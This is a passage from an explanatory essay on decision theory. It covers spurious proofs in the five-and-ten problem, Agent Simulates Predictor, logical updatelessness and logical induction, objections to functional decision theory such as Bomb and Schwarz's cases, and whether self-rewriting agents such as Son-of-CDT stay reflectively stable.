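Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved that it would get $0 if it took the $10, and the proof is correct only because the agent rejects the $10. More thought won't help, since nothing the agent has proved is false.

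Step 2 depends on how the agent's program uses its proofs. A commenter on *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* points out that proving one will take the $5 isn't the same as taking it. A program might have a "chicken rule": if it proves that it will take the $5, it takes the $10. Since the world pays $10 to an agent that takes the $10, a proof that the agent would get $0 for taking it is also a proof that the agent won't take it. An agent with the chicken rule would then take the $10, making that conclusion false, so no such proof exists if the agent's axioms are sound.

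An argument by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen shows that Soares and Fallenstein's agent has similar protection when it reasons about itself. If its axioms proved that it wouldn't take some action, they would also prove, by explosion, that this action led to the best outcome. Unless the agent had already found another action that provably led to the best outcome, it would then take this one, and its axioms would have proved something false. So if its axioms are sound, the agent either gets the best outcome or never finds a spurious proof.

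The seemingly simpler assumption that agents are always slightly unsure what they will do, because hardware can fail, does not solve the problem. An agent that is 95% certain it faces the five-and-ten problem can still find the spurious proof for that case. Like the EDT agent that takes $1 instead of $100, it may also reject the larger bill because it associates taking that bill with a cosmic ray.

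Another remedy is for the agent to try each action occasionally, at moments it can't foresee. It will then learn from experience that the $10 bill is worth $10. However, taking an action at random can have different results from taking it reliably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine such an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its program. The interviewer can't foresee a random theft and may forgive a single lapse, so the agent gains when it tries stealing. If it concludes that it should steal routinely, the interviewer will see this in the program and won't hire it.

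When people decide, they do something that lets them take the $10, and nobody has yet written down what it is. That is why the example interests Demski and Garrabrant, who aren't worried that future machines will leave $10 bills behind.

### When the agent can predict the predictor

Learning too much about someone else can also hurt an agent. In a game devised by Vladimir Slepnev, a person and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise both get nothing. The person has heard that UDT agents are superb predictors, and so writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, which is the best reply, so it gets $1 while the person gets $9, even though the agent is the better predictor.

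Gary Drescher described the same trouble in a version of Newcomb's problem now called Agent Simulates Predictor. The agent has far more computing power than the predictor, so it can run the predictor's program and learn what is in the opaque box. It then treats the contents as fixed and takes both boxes. The predictor can't run the agent's program, but it can work out by general reasoning that such an agent will take both, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

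*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives a formal version in which the predictor has stronger axioms and the agent can search further. The predictor searches for proofs up to a certain length in ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, which can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound. The agent searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic. The predictor's search is finite, so Peano arithmetic can prove how it ends by going through it step by step.

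If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000. If the box is empty, it proves that taking both is worth $1,000, and it can't prove that taking one is worth more. Either way it takes both. The predictor quickly proves this in ZFC and leaves the box empty.

The agent does well if it and the predictor swap methods. The predictor searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic, and the agent searches ZFC proofs up to a certain length. The agent can't run the predictor's unlimited search, but it can quickly prove that it will take one box if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that it will. It therefore knows that the forecast will match its choice without knowing what the forecast is. It proves that taking one box is worth $1,000,000, finds no proof of a higher payoff, and takes one box.

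One commenter suggests that taking both boxes might be right in the first case, because the agent can't prove from its own axioms that the predictor's axioms are consistent. The commenter still worries that the agent proves one-boxing would get it nothing and doesn't prove it would get a million dollars.

In Demski's toy model in *Logical Time*, where theorems with short proofs come first, an agent that can search longer proofs is later than a predictor that can't. But stronger axioms allow shorter proofs, so a predictor with stronger axioms is later in a different respect. In the failing case, the agent can search longer proofs, the predictor has stronger axioms, and each can work out what the other will do. The agent can't detect this loop because its axioms are too weak. As far as it can tell, the predictor's forecast has a short proof and so comes before its choice.

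### Thinking as a kind of updating

Once the agent has calculated that the box is empty, it is in much the same position as an agent that can see the contents through glass, because acting on the result of a calculation is also a form of updating. A fully updateless agent would have to choose its policy before doing the calculations it needs to work out which policies are good. Demski and Garrabrant list "logical updatelessness" among the open problems of decision theory.

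Logical counterfactual mugging illustrates the difficulty by replacing the coin with a calculation. The predictor asks for $10 if some distant digit of π is even, and if it is odd, gives $100 to agents that would have paid. Before calculating the digit, the agent might reasonably give each result a probability of one half, so paying has an expected value of $45, as it did with the coin. Once the agent has calculated that the digit is even, it knows that nobody will receive the $100 in any possible world.

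Let p be the probability that the agent's early beliefs give to an odd digit. By those beliefs, paying is worth

p × $100 − (1 − p) × $10

This is positive whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. Paying may seem reasonable when the $100 depends on a digit that nobody has calculated. But if the $100 depends on whether 91 is prime, an agent that relied on beliefs it held before it could divide 91 by 7 might give up $10 for the sake of a world in which 91 is prime.

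An agent that chooses early needs sensible probabilities for mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved or refuted. Ordinary probability theory doesn't supply them, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1 from the start. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and several colleagues introduced in 2016, treats these probabilities as prices in a market where simple programs trade in mathematical statements. It sets the prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits at limited risk. Over time it learns to predict results before it can prove them. According to Demski, it also learns to predict what stronger axioms would prove, so extra computing time can make up for weaker axioms.

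However, logical induction guarantees little about early prices, which an updateless agent would have to use. It also doesn't provide counterpossibles. In a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski says that the what-ifs people have managed to extract from it are closer to EDT's. The 2018 post *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* proposed a way to construct better what-ifs that would handle problems like Agent Simulates Predictor, but its author later added a note saying the proposal had major flaws.

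UDT 2, a later version of the theory, represents a policy as a program instead of a table of responses, so the agent can settle on a policy early and let the program do more computation later. The agent also decides how long to think before it settles, but it can do this well only if its earliest beliefs reflect how unreliable they are.

Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) examines a simpler procedure, in which the agent runs a logical inductor for a short, fixed time and chooses the policy that looks best according to the inductor's probabilities. The agent then thinks for longer and does what the policy prescribes. In Agent Simulates Predictor, an agent that chooses its policy before it has worked out the forecast can expect the forecast to match that policy, so it chooses to take one box. In logical counterfactual mugging, the agent chooses to pay if it chooses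 its policy before it knows the digit.

The result then depends on how long the first stage lasts. If it is too long, the agent already knows the forecast or the digit, and if it is too short, the prices are still chaotic and the policy may be absurd. Demski regards this as a real trade-off. An agent that would pay even when the calculation is easy has to take crazier possibilities seriously, and policy selection includes no rule for when to end the first stage. In a comment, Richard Ngo asks why the inductor couldn't choose the stopping point at a still earlier stage, but the agent would then have to trust even less reliable prices.

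### Learning from repetition

An agent might instead learn from experience how its choices correlate with what happens. If Newcomb's problem recurs every day, almost any ordinary learning program ends up taking one box, because it gets a million dollars on the days it does. It doesn't have to distinguish causal connections from logical ones. But such programs fail in repeated counterfactual mugging, where each payment seems to lose them money and gain them nothing, and in repeated XOR blackmail.

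Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning for agents that are too small to hold a complete model of their world, which may include predictors that model them. Each hypothesis describes some features of the world and leaves others open, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across the open features. Kosoy told the podcast AXRP (2021) that the theory "basically solves all the paradoxes", including Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging. More exactly, Kosoy claims that in repeated versions of these problems, infra-Bayesian agents eventually earn as much as FDT agents if the problem meets a condition called pseudocausality.

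Roughly, pseudocausality requires that if a predictor is wrong about the agent's policy, the agent's behaviour has some chance of exposing the error. If the predictor in Drescher's problem with transparent boxes is perfect, an agent that plans for the worst has to allow for a forecast that it would take both boxes. The large box would then always be empty, and the agent could never show what it would have done with a full one. Kosoy's claim therefore excludes this version, but it covers one in which the predictor sometimes errs, because the large box is then occasionally full and the agent can show that it leaves the $1,000. FDT recommends one-boxing in both versions, so pseudocausality is a little stricter than what FDT needs.

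An agent of this kind can match FDT's earnings without evaluating any counterpossibles, but it needs many similar rounds to learn from. Kosoy still sees a major open challenge in one-off meetings between agents that can read each other's programs and must learn from experience what those programs mean.

### Which function is a machine computing?

MacAskill has another objection, which would apply even if someone produced a good account of counterpossibles. FDT assumes that an agent and a predictor can run the same algorithm, and he doubts that there is any fact about which algorithm a physical system runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one wouldn't. If the sign has its usual meaning, the calculator works out each sum and gives the negative of the answer. If the sign marks positive numbers in that country, the calculator does the same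 sums as an ordinary one in a different notation.

In MacAskill's view, there are just two physical processes, and which algorithm each one runs depends on how someone interprets its output. If the same is true of an agent and a predictor's simulation of it, FDT recommends taking one box under one interpretation and both boxes under another. A theory of when two systems run the same algorithm might not help, because most such theories allow a system to run many algorithms at once. If part of the American economy happened to match the agent's decision procedure, the agent would have to imagine the economy changing along with its choice.

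A commenter replies that the labels don't matter. If the agent outputs "two-box" and its simulation outputs "deux boîtes", each step of one still corresponds to a step of the other. The two also differ in weight and power consumption, but those differences don't affect the payoff. This seems a good answer to the calculator example. A predictor that used the foreign machine would have to connect its display to the box, and a proof of the kind Soares and Fallenstein's agent looks for would include that connection, whatever the minus sign meant. The economy example is harder to dismiss. Demski agrees that a successful account must not have that consequence, and calls this one of the main obstacles to finding one.

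Demski's broader defence is that the rival theories face the same difficulty. He thinks the lack of an account of logical counterfactuals would seem damning if some other theory could avoid this problem. But an EDT agent that can prove what it will do has to divide by zero when it evaluates its other options, and CDT needs someone to supply a problem's causal structure, just as FDT needs someone to supply its graph. A robot that plays repeatedly against an exact copy of itself might find it easier to learn that it controls the copy than that the two run on separate computers. Demski adds that anyone who thinks suffering depends on which computations occur in a brain must already accept that there is a fact about which ones occur.

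The comparison with CDT is only partly convincing, because causal theorists can say exactly what to delete and recompute once they have a causal model. Demski had also argued that physical what-ifs must be mathematical ones, because physics is mathematics. He withdrew this argument when a commenter objected that we can suppose a physical system is in a different state without contradicting any mathematics.

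Standard game theory judges a change of strategy by holding the other players' strategies fixed. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) instead defines an "embedded equilibrium", in which each player's strategy is a best response when the comparison allows for functional relations between the players. If two players' policies are linked in this way, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. But the definition presupposes a commonly agreed method for working out what would happen if a player behaved differently, so someone still has to supply the information that FDT takes from its graph.

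## Which of the theories is the most natural, and do their verdicts hold up?

The table gives each theory's recommendation in six of the problems described so far. It assumes that the predictor models the agent's reasoning without creating anything conscious, so the agent can be sure it is the real participant. A dagger (†) marks a disputed verdict.

| | CDT | EDT | TDT | FDT | UDT 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
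| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes | One box † | One box | One box | One box |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Abstain † | Smoke | Smoke | Smoke † |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay † | Pay |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse † | Pay † | Pay |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |

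EDT has daggers because an EDT agent that accepts the tickle defence takes both boxes and smokes. UDT 1.1 smokes if its prior treats its policy as independent of the lesion. But its formula conditions on the policy, so a prior that connects the two could make it abstain. In most accounts, TDT refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, though the LessWrong Wiki describes its answer as seemingly undefined.

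FDT's daggers concern things the agent has already seen. *Operationalizing FDT* describes two ways to define an intervention on a node, only one of which makes the agent forget what it has observed downstream of that node. The choice of definition makes no difference in an ordinary causal graph, because nobody has seen the effects of an act before choosing it. But in FDT's graph, the hitchhiker's arrival in the city is downstream of her output, and if she holds her arrival fixed, she won't pay.

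Yudkowsky and Soares are inconsistent about whether to include the observation. Their general formula leaves it out, their expression for the transparent boxes includes it, and their calculation from that expression leaves it out again. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* reads the published formula as one that updates. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that updates on the coin refuses to pay, while one that follows the policy version of FDT pays.

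### Five standards

People who call a decision theory natural may mean that it is simple, that it is fully specified, that its followers do well, that it agrees with common judgement, or that it is the best theory to adopt by its own standard.

EDT is the simplest. It needs only probabilities and utilities, whereas CDT also needs a graph of causes and FDT needs a graph of logical dependence. FDT's formula is about as short as CDT's, but its verdicts depend heavily on the graph.

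CDT and EDT are the best specified. Soares and Levinstein concede that a full specification of FDT would require a theory of logical counterfactuals and of similarity between algorithms. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT has a mathematical foundation in a *representation theorem* proved by Joyce. The theorem says that anyone whose preferences and beliefs satisfy certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. They say it covers FDT because it leaves open how to suppose that one performs an act. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, doubts this. The theorem assumes that probabilities stay coherent under the supposition, which is hard to guarantee when the supposition is mathematically false. It also assumes that the agent performs the act in the supposed case. But when an FDT agent supposes that it refuses to pay a blackmailer, it mostly imagines getting no letter,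 and so having nothing to refuse.

TDT arguably agrees best with common judgement about the cases in the table. Most people would smoke in the lesion case and pay the driver in the hitchhiker case, and many think it absurd to pay in counterfactual mugging. By this standard, CDT gets the hitchhiker wrong, EDT gets both the hitchhiker and the lesion wrong, and UDT gets the mugging wrong. But TDT also takes only one box when both are transparent, and the most common view is that one should take both.

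UDT and the policy version of FDT do best on stability, which the next section discusses. UDT also has the highest expected payoff if it is calculated from the prior. FDT's defenders make a broader claim about payoff, and most of their case depends on it.

### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory does best everywhere, since somebody could always reward agents for following a rival. They claim that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in every *fair* problem, meaning one in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. By this definition, a problem is unfair if a mind-reader gives $1,000,000 to followers of EDT, or pays people in one game for what they would do in another. Yudkowsky and Soares couldn't construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT lost.

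Yudkowsky and Soares found a problem that shows what is wrong with the definition. A copy of Fiona, their FDT agent, presses one of two buttons, and each player wins $100 for pressing the button the copy doesn't press. Fiona always loses because she does whatever her copy does, while agents that follow other theories may win. The game seems to meet the definition, since the rules refer only to which button a player presses, yet it is intuitively unfair to Fiona. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather compare her result with that of Carl, their CDT agent, when he plays against a copy of himself. But they don't know how to find such a counterpart for every problem, or whether one always exists.

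Schwarz thinks the definition has a deeper problem, which is that "depends" can be read in several ways. If an outcome counts as depending on any act that is evidence for it, EDT will often do better than FDT. Causalists will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on the contents of a box that the agent can't affect. Schwarz sees a reading on which FDT usually does best, but he considers it tailored to FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar complaint about the argument from dominance. They say that every way of constructing what-ifs has its own notion of dominance, so dominance can't decide between theories. By the same reasoning, a notion of fairness that relies on what-ifs can't decide between them either.

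In a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski proposes a clearer standard, expected utility according to the prior that defines the problem. He pictures a one-player game as a tree of chance events and choices, with a payoff at the end of each branch. The payoffs can't depend directly on the agent's method of deciding, so every problem such a tree represents is fair, and UDT follows the best strategy for the whole tree. MacAskill objects that an agent who once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches would have to choose avocado even after finding that she prefers hummus. Demski answers that the best policy by her prior is to eat whichever she turns out to like.

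This makes the claim about payoff precise, but also nearly true by definition, since the theory maximises the quantity that Demski uses to judge it. As he says, it doesn't cover games with several players or uncertainty about logic, which were FDT's main focus. A causalist can still check the claim, though, so it isn't empty. If a thousand agents of each kind face the transparent boxes, FDT agents will average about $990,000 and CDT agents about $11,000. A CDT agent choosing a theory beforehand would take these figures seriously.

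Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on average. He thinks a better test is to put agents in the same situation, however it came about, and see which does best. In front of two full boxes, the CDT agent always leaves with $1,000 more. Demski objects to posing a problem without saying how agents would predictably come to face it. CDT does better on Schwarz's test and UDT on Demski's, so neither test is neutral.

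Average wealth can also count against FDT. MacAskill imagines that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and that the predictor knows only where people come from. An FDT agent takes both boxes because the forecast doesn't model her reasoning, even though one-boxers are richer on average. Neal makes the same point with a predictor who sorts people into categories. He argues that if "Why ain'cha rich?" has any force against CDT, it has as much against FDT. FDT's defenders can reply that a Scot who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than a Scot who takes one. But causalists have long given the same reply, so FDT's defenders can't rely on one-boxers being richer. They have to show that the agent herself would have been richer with a different output.

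MacAskill also argues that FDT's advice changes too abruptly. Imagine a lesion that affects both people's choices and the contents of the box, and alter it little by little until it becomes a predictor. At some point a tiny physical change switches FDT's advice from two boxes to one. Demski replies that every theory that maximises expected utility has such thresholds. An uncertain agent's calculation does change smoothly. Let c be its probability that a 99% accurate forecast depends on its output. One-boxing gains $979,000 if it does and loses $1,000 if it doesn't, so the expected gain is

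c × $979,000 − (1 − c) × $1,000 = c × $980,000 − $1,000

The agent takes one box if c is greater than about one in a thousand. This answers the worry about sudden jumps in advice, but not the worry that nothing in the physical process determines whether the dependence exists.

### Bomb

MacAskill's best-known case against FDT is Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left if and only if the simulation took Right. The predictor makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, and she left a note saying that she predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will predict her choices again.

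CDT and EDT agents take Right and lose $100. An FDT agent considers what would follow if its function output "Left" on seeing the bomb. In that case, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen this and left the bomb out. If the agent values its life at $1,000,000, as in earlier examples, the expected losses are

Left: 10⁻²⁴ × $1,000,000 = $10⁻¹⁸

Right: almost exactly $100

So the FDT agent takes Left and burns to death, knowing that it will.

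MacAskill says this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act will bring should choose the act with the highest utility. Such an agent has no uncertainty to average over, so MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory should respect the principle. He says a version for near-certainty would do just as well for people who hold that one should never be completely certain of a fact about the world.

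Demski compares the complaint to that of a gambler who takes a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour, loses, and then calls the bet irrational. In the problem, agents disposed to take Left almost never see a bomb. The comparison defends the disposition better than it defends the act, because the gambler can't withdraw his bet, while the agent facing the bomb can still take Right.

Another commenter points out that MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty Left box, it would take Left, and the predictor would include a bomb only by mistake. The agent's response to a bomb would then have no effect on the prediction, so even UDT would recommend Right. If the simulated agent saw a bomb, the real agent can't be sure that it isn't the simulation. The commenter still thinks a selfish person should take Right, because the choice affects her own future only if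 she is real. UDT's utility function can't represent this kind of selfishness, so the commenter concludes that Bomb may be a problem for UDT as a theory for humans, though not for machines built without selfish values.

Part of the horror at taking Left may come from doubting the story. Let d be the agent's prior probability that the predictor is a fraud who always puts a bomb in Left. A policy of taking Left costs about d × $1,000,000, and a policy of taking Right costs $100. If d is above one in ten thousand, an FDT agent that chooses policies takes Right as well. In practice, hardly anyone following FDT would die this way. MacAskill's objection still applies to the case as he describes it, where the agent has no such doubts. Anyone who accepts FDT's reasoning about the transparent boxes has accepted the principle behind taking Left, and must either accept that verdict too or reconsider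 the one about the boxes.

### Schwarz's cases

Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, describes a cheaper version of blackmail, in which an agent can escape ruin by paying $1, once, to a blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting how her victims will respond. An FDT agent refuses because agents who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz calls the advice to refuse "insane", since the agent is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

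As in mechanical blackmail, the advice depends on how often the blackmailer wrongly targets people who would refuse. If ruin costs $1,000,000, refusing to pay the $1 is better only if she makes this mistake less than once in a million times. An FDT agent pays the dollar if she makes it more often than that, even if she is still very accurate. A commenter on Schwarz's post argues that the cases where FDT does worse are either impossible or less likely than those where it does better. Schwarz replies that nothing in his examples is impossible, and that a population's average success is the wrong test.

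In Schwarz's version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, each twin gets five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Schwarz thinks a rational twin confesses, but he grants that twins who stay silent do better, and that similar situations have often arisen in human evolution. He would deal with such situations by changing what agents want. If each twin minds the other's sentence as much as her own, staying silent is never worse for her. Likewise, a proud victim might prefer ruining a blackmailer to paying her. For a world like ours, Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about others.

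This may explain much of how people behave without requiring a new decision theory. But it doesn't help the selfish twins in the original problem, who still get five years each. Schwarz's caring agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise.

His most original case, *Procreation*, involves no predictor. A man is deciding whether to have a child, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. He would rather exist miserably than not exist. Suppose he values a childless life at 100, life as a miserable parent at 60 and never existing at 0. Let p be the probability that his father followed FDT, and assume that otherwise his father would have had him anyway. For an FDT agent, the options are worth

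Have a child: 60

Have no child: (1 − p) × 100

If p is above 0.4, he has the child and is miserable. A CDT agent in his place takes his own existence for granted, has no child and gets 100.

One commenter objects that the story contradicts itself, because the father's choice would have depended on the grandfather's, and so on without end. Schwarz answers that he meant a case where the connection is only probable, which contains no contradiction. A commenter on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"* accepts the conclusion, saying a simple expected-value calculation favours having the child.

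A better reply goes back to Fiona's buttons. The happy CDT son exists because his father probably followed FDT. If his father had followed CDT, the father too would have chosen to have no children. To treat the theories alike, one should compare an FDT son of an FDT father with a CDT son of a CDT father, but that CDT son wouldn't exist. However, the son's way of deciding had no effect on his father. Anyone who could choose the son's decision theory today, for the son's sake, would choose CDT. So FDT doesn't always recommend acting on the most useful disposition to have.

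### Act, disposition and procedure

Some of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: which act is rational, which disposition is best to have, and which procedure is best to build into an agent. MacAskill uses chess to explain why a standard for judging acts may be a poor procedure for choosing them. Checkmate determines who has won, but a player does better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early, than by thinking only about checkmate.

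MacAskill thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares switch between these questions. They argue, for example, that supporters of every theory would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and that it would be strange if a different theory were correct. MacAskill replies that what he would want for his daughter depends on the world she lives in. He would hope she followed CDT if the predictors were long dead and he knew what was in the boxes, and anything but FDT if people burned its followers at the stake. He adds that no brain could carry out any of these theories' calculations from moment to moment, so the best procedure is a collection of rough rules.

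The best disposition may also be a mixture. Sjölander shows that people who choose at random can get the highest average payoff if the forecast responds weakly to a slight tendency to two-box and strongly to a marked one. Suppose the predictor leaves the opaque box empty only when she thinks two-boxing is more likely than not. Someone who rolls dice to take both boxes 49% of the time will always find the million, and will average $490 more than someone who always takes one box.

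MacAskill's alternative is *global CDT*, which evaluates acts, characters and rules separately by their expected effects. Under this theory, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even when one should be the sort of person who cooperates, for instance because others can tell what sort of person one is. This removes much of the dispute about the hitchhiker. A causalist can agree that, before meeting the driver, a traveller should become someone who will pay, and that a designer should build agents that pay. The causalist can still hold that once the traveller reaches the city, paying only costs her money.

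*Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* (2026) goes further and argues that decision theory concerns only which decisions are wise, not which dispositions are desirable or how to program an AI. A commenter calls this defining one's way to victory. Under this definition, FDT's defenders can still claim that an act is wise when it comes from the best policy, as Gauthier claimed about dispositions. Demski claims this, and thinks separating the questions only makes the claim clearer. He points out that global CDT can also evaluate the output of an algorithm for a given input. If changing that output would also change what the predictor's simulation did, the best output in Bomb is "Left".

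Global CDT and FDT also differ on which disposition to choose once the forecast has been made. Suppose the predictor filled the boxes yesterday, and today the agent can choose which disposition to have when she opens them. Under global CDT, she should become a two-boxer, because her choice today can't affect yesterday's forecast. Under FDT, she should become a one-boxer if the predictor worked out how she would make today's choice.

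## Would an agent that could rewrite itself change its decision theory?

People can't choose their dispositions at will, but a computer program might be able to edit its own code, or write a new program and hand control to it. A decision theory is *reflectively stable* if it doesn't recommend that an agent with this power replace it. CDT is not reflectively stable. According to the blog post *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, any sufficiently powerful agent built to use CDT would soon rewrite itself to stop using it. It wouldn't necessarily switch to FDT or UDT, though, because a CDT agent judges a rewrite, like any other action, by what it would cause.

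### One rewrite, two forecasts

Suppose a CDT agent will face Newcomb's problem on Wednesday, with a predictor that is right 99% of the time. The agent has one chance to rewrite itself, at noon on Tuesday.

In one version, the predictor reads the agent's program on Tuesday evening and then fills the boxes. The predictor will read whatever program the agent writes at noon, so the rewrite causally affects the forecast. Becoming a one-boxer is therefore worth $990,000 to the agent and staying a two-boxer only $11,000, the same figures that EDT gives for the two acts. The agent rewrites itself, and on Wednesday it leaves behind $1,000 that it would have taken under its old program.

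In the other version, the predictor read the program on Monday and filled the boxes that night. A rewrite on Tuesday can't affect what is in the opaque box, so becoming a one-boxer would only cost the agent $1,000, and it doesn't rewrite itself. This holds even if it knows that the predictor studied its program well enough to foresee on Monday what it would do at noon on Tuesday. A CDT agent ignores any link between the rewrite and Monday's forecast, just as it ignores the link between its act and the forecast. If it took into account that the predictor had foreseen the rewrite, it would be reasoning like a TDT agent, and would take one box without needing a rewrite.

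Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* gives an example with copies. Twenty players each choose, without communicating, between adding $2,000 to every other player's winnings and adding $5,000 to their own. If they all choose the first option, each gets 19 × $2,000 = $38,000. If they all choose the second, each gets $5,000. A selfish CDT agent learns one morning that it will play the next day, and that a powerful being will copy it that night to create the other 19 players. The being also gives it a book on self-hypnosis. The agent should spend the day hypnotising itself into cooperating, because the copies will inherit the result. If the being had already copied it the night before, the hypnosis would affect only the agent's own choice and cost it $5,000.

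### Son-of-CDT

An agent that expects many such problems doesn't have to prepare for each one separately. Oesterheld describes a general rewrite that a CDT agent could make at some time *t*: from then on, do whatever it would have committed itself at *t* to doing in the situation it is now in. In the notation used for the other theories, this is

Son-of-CDT: choose the policy π with the highest Eₜ[U | do(successor's policy = π)], then do what π assigns to o

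Here o is what the successor has observed, and Eₜ is the expected value according to the agent's beliefs at the time of the rewrite. The successor follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations, as in UDT 1.1, but unlike UDT it evaluates policies only by what the rewrite causes.

According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, the successor that a CDT agent builds takes one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor examined the successor, but takes both if the predictor examined the original agent and worked out what successor it would build. The moment of the rewrite thus acquires what Arbital calls "magical significance", and that same moment remains significant for any further agents the successor builds.

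Whether the forecast comes before or after the rewrite is only a rough guide to what the successor will do. Suppose the predictor copies the program before the rewrite and makes its forecast from that copy afterward. The rewrite doesn't affect the forecast, so the successor still takes both boxes. It also defects against a twin in a distant galaxy that no signal from the rewrite could have reached. If a predictor uses both an old copy and some information about the new program, the successor takes one box when being a one-boxer raises the chance of a full box by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

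A blackmailer can exploit this blind spot. Suppose the blackmailer in the earlier example copied the agent's program on Monday, and the agent can rewrite itself on Tuesday. On Wednesday she will use the old copy to predict how the agent rewrote itself, then decide whether to start the program that would ruin them both. On Tuesday the CDT agent assumes it can't influence her decision. If she starts the program, a successor that pays loses $1,000 and one that refuses loses $1,000,000. If she doesn't, neither loses anything. So the agent builds a successor that pays. The blackmailer predicts this and starts the program. Soares and Fallenstein used a similar case in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* to argue that a CDT agent can still be blackmailed in some cases even if it can rewrite itself.

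Son-of-CDT seems to be reflectively stable, since its policy is already the best one by its own standard. But hardly anyone would propose, on its merits, a theory in which the number of boxes an agent should take depends on when it rewrote itself. CDT's instability may be a reason to reject it, but stability can't be enough to make a theory correct.

A causalist can also deny that instability is a fault. If a mind-reader paid a fortune to agents that always choose the option that comes first alphabetically, any agent that wanted the money would have a reason to adopt that rule, whatever decision theory it started with. No theory is stable in every possible environment, so anyone who claims that a theory is stable has to specify the environments in which it is.

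### What an EDT agent would become

An EDT agent already takes one box, even if the predictor examined it long ago. It has a reason to rewrite itself when it expects to learn something that will make it act against its present wishes. In counterfactual mugging, for example, it would commit at any time before seeing the coin to paying. Oesterheld concludes that, in general, an EDT agent would make itself updateless about everything it learned from then on, even if a predictor had modeled its past self.

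Oesterheld uses another version of the twenty-player game to show what such an agent would want to avoid. Cooperating now gives each other player $2, defecting gives the defector $5, and the players are strangers who think alike. One of them has decided to cooperate and is about to post her reply when a postal worker, who almost always predicts correctly, tells her that 18 of the other 19 will defect. She would now get $2 from the one remaining cooperator if she cooperated, and $7 if she defected. Before the conversation, her choice was evidence of what the others would do, but the postal worker has given her much better evidence, so under EDT she defects. The postal worker has told the other players his predictions too, and most of them defect for the same reason. If everyone defects, each gets $5 instead of the $38 they would have got if everyone had cooperated.

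An EDT agent that foresaw the conversation would rewrite itself beforehand to cooperate whatever it heard, since doing so would be evidence that players who think like it were doing the same. A CDT agent wouldn't, because its rewrite would have no effect on the other players. The EDT agent's successor would therefore cooperate with strangers who reason as it does, while the CDT agent's successor, Son-of-CDT, would cooperate only with agents whose choices the rewrite influenced.

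The EDT agent's successor isn't quite a UDT agent either, because it starts from what the agent knew at the time of the rewrite. If the agent has already seen the coin land heads, it has no reason to become an agent that pays for that toss, whereas a UDT agent would pay because it decides from its original prior.

Some people expect CDT and EDT agents to end up close to TDT or UDT if they can commit themselves far enough in advance. This is plausible for EDT, since an agent that rewrote itself before observing anything would take little as given. Rewriting early helps a CDT agent too, because fewer forecasts of its behavior will predate the rewrite. But rewriting early doesn't help with forecasts based on its designers' plans, or with distant agents that the rewrite will never affect.

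### Updateless agents that leave themselves alone

A UDT agent already acts the way it would have wanted to commit itself to act, so it should have no reason to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues set out to prove this because, as far as they knew, nobody had published such a theorem. They say an agent's properties *tile* if the agent has no motive to change them, so the properties repeat over time like tiles across a floor.

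Earlier researchers studied agents that act only on what they can prove, and ran into Löb's theorem. To trust a successor that relies on the same axioms, such an agent would like to prove that whatever those axioms prove is true, but the theorem prevents this. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that agents that reason with probabilities don't face this obstacle, so Demski and colleagues study agents that maximise expected utility.

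In their model, a self-modifying action forces the agent to give certain responses later. For example, a robot might use a soldering iron to rewire itself so that it will take one box. Every such action has a harmless imitation that looks the same to an observer, such as pretending to solder. Any policy π that includes self-modification can be converted by replacing each self-modifying action with its imitation and writing the responses that the action would have forced directly into the policy, until no self-modification is left. The result is the *effective policy*, eff(π), which produces the same outward behaviour as π.

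The theorem depends on an assumption called *Policy Fairness*: if two policies have the same effective policy, they have the same expected utility. This rules out the mind-reader, who pays agents for what goes on inside them. The proof is short:

1. Let π be any policy that includes self-modification.
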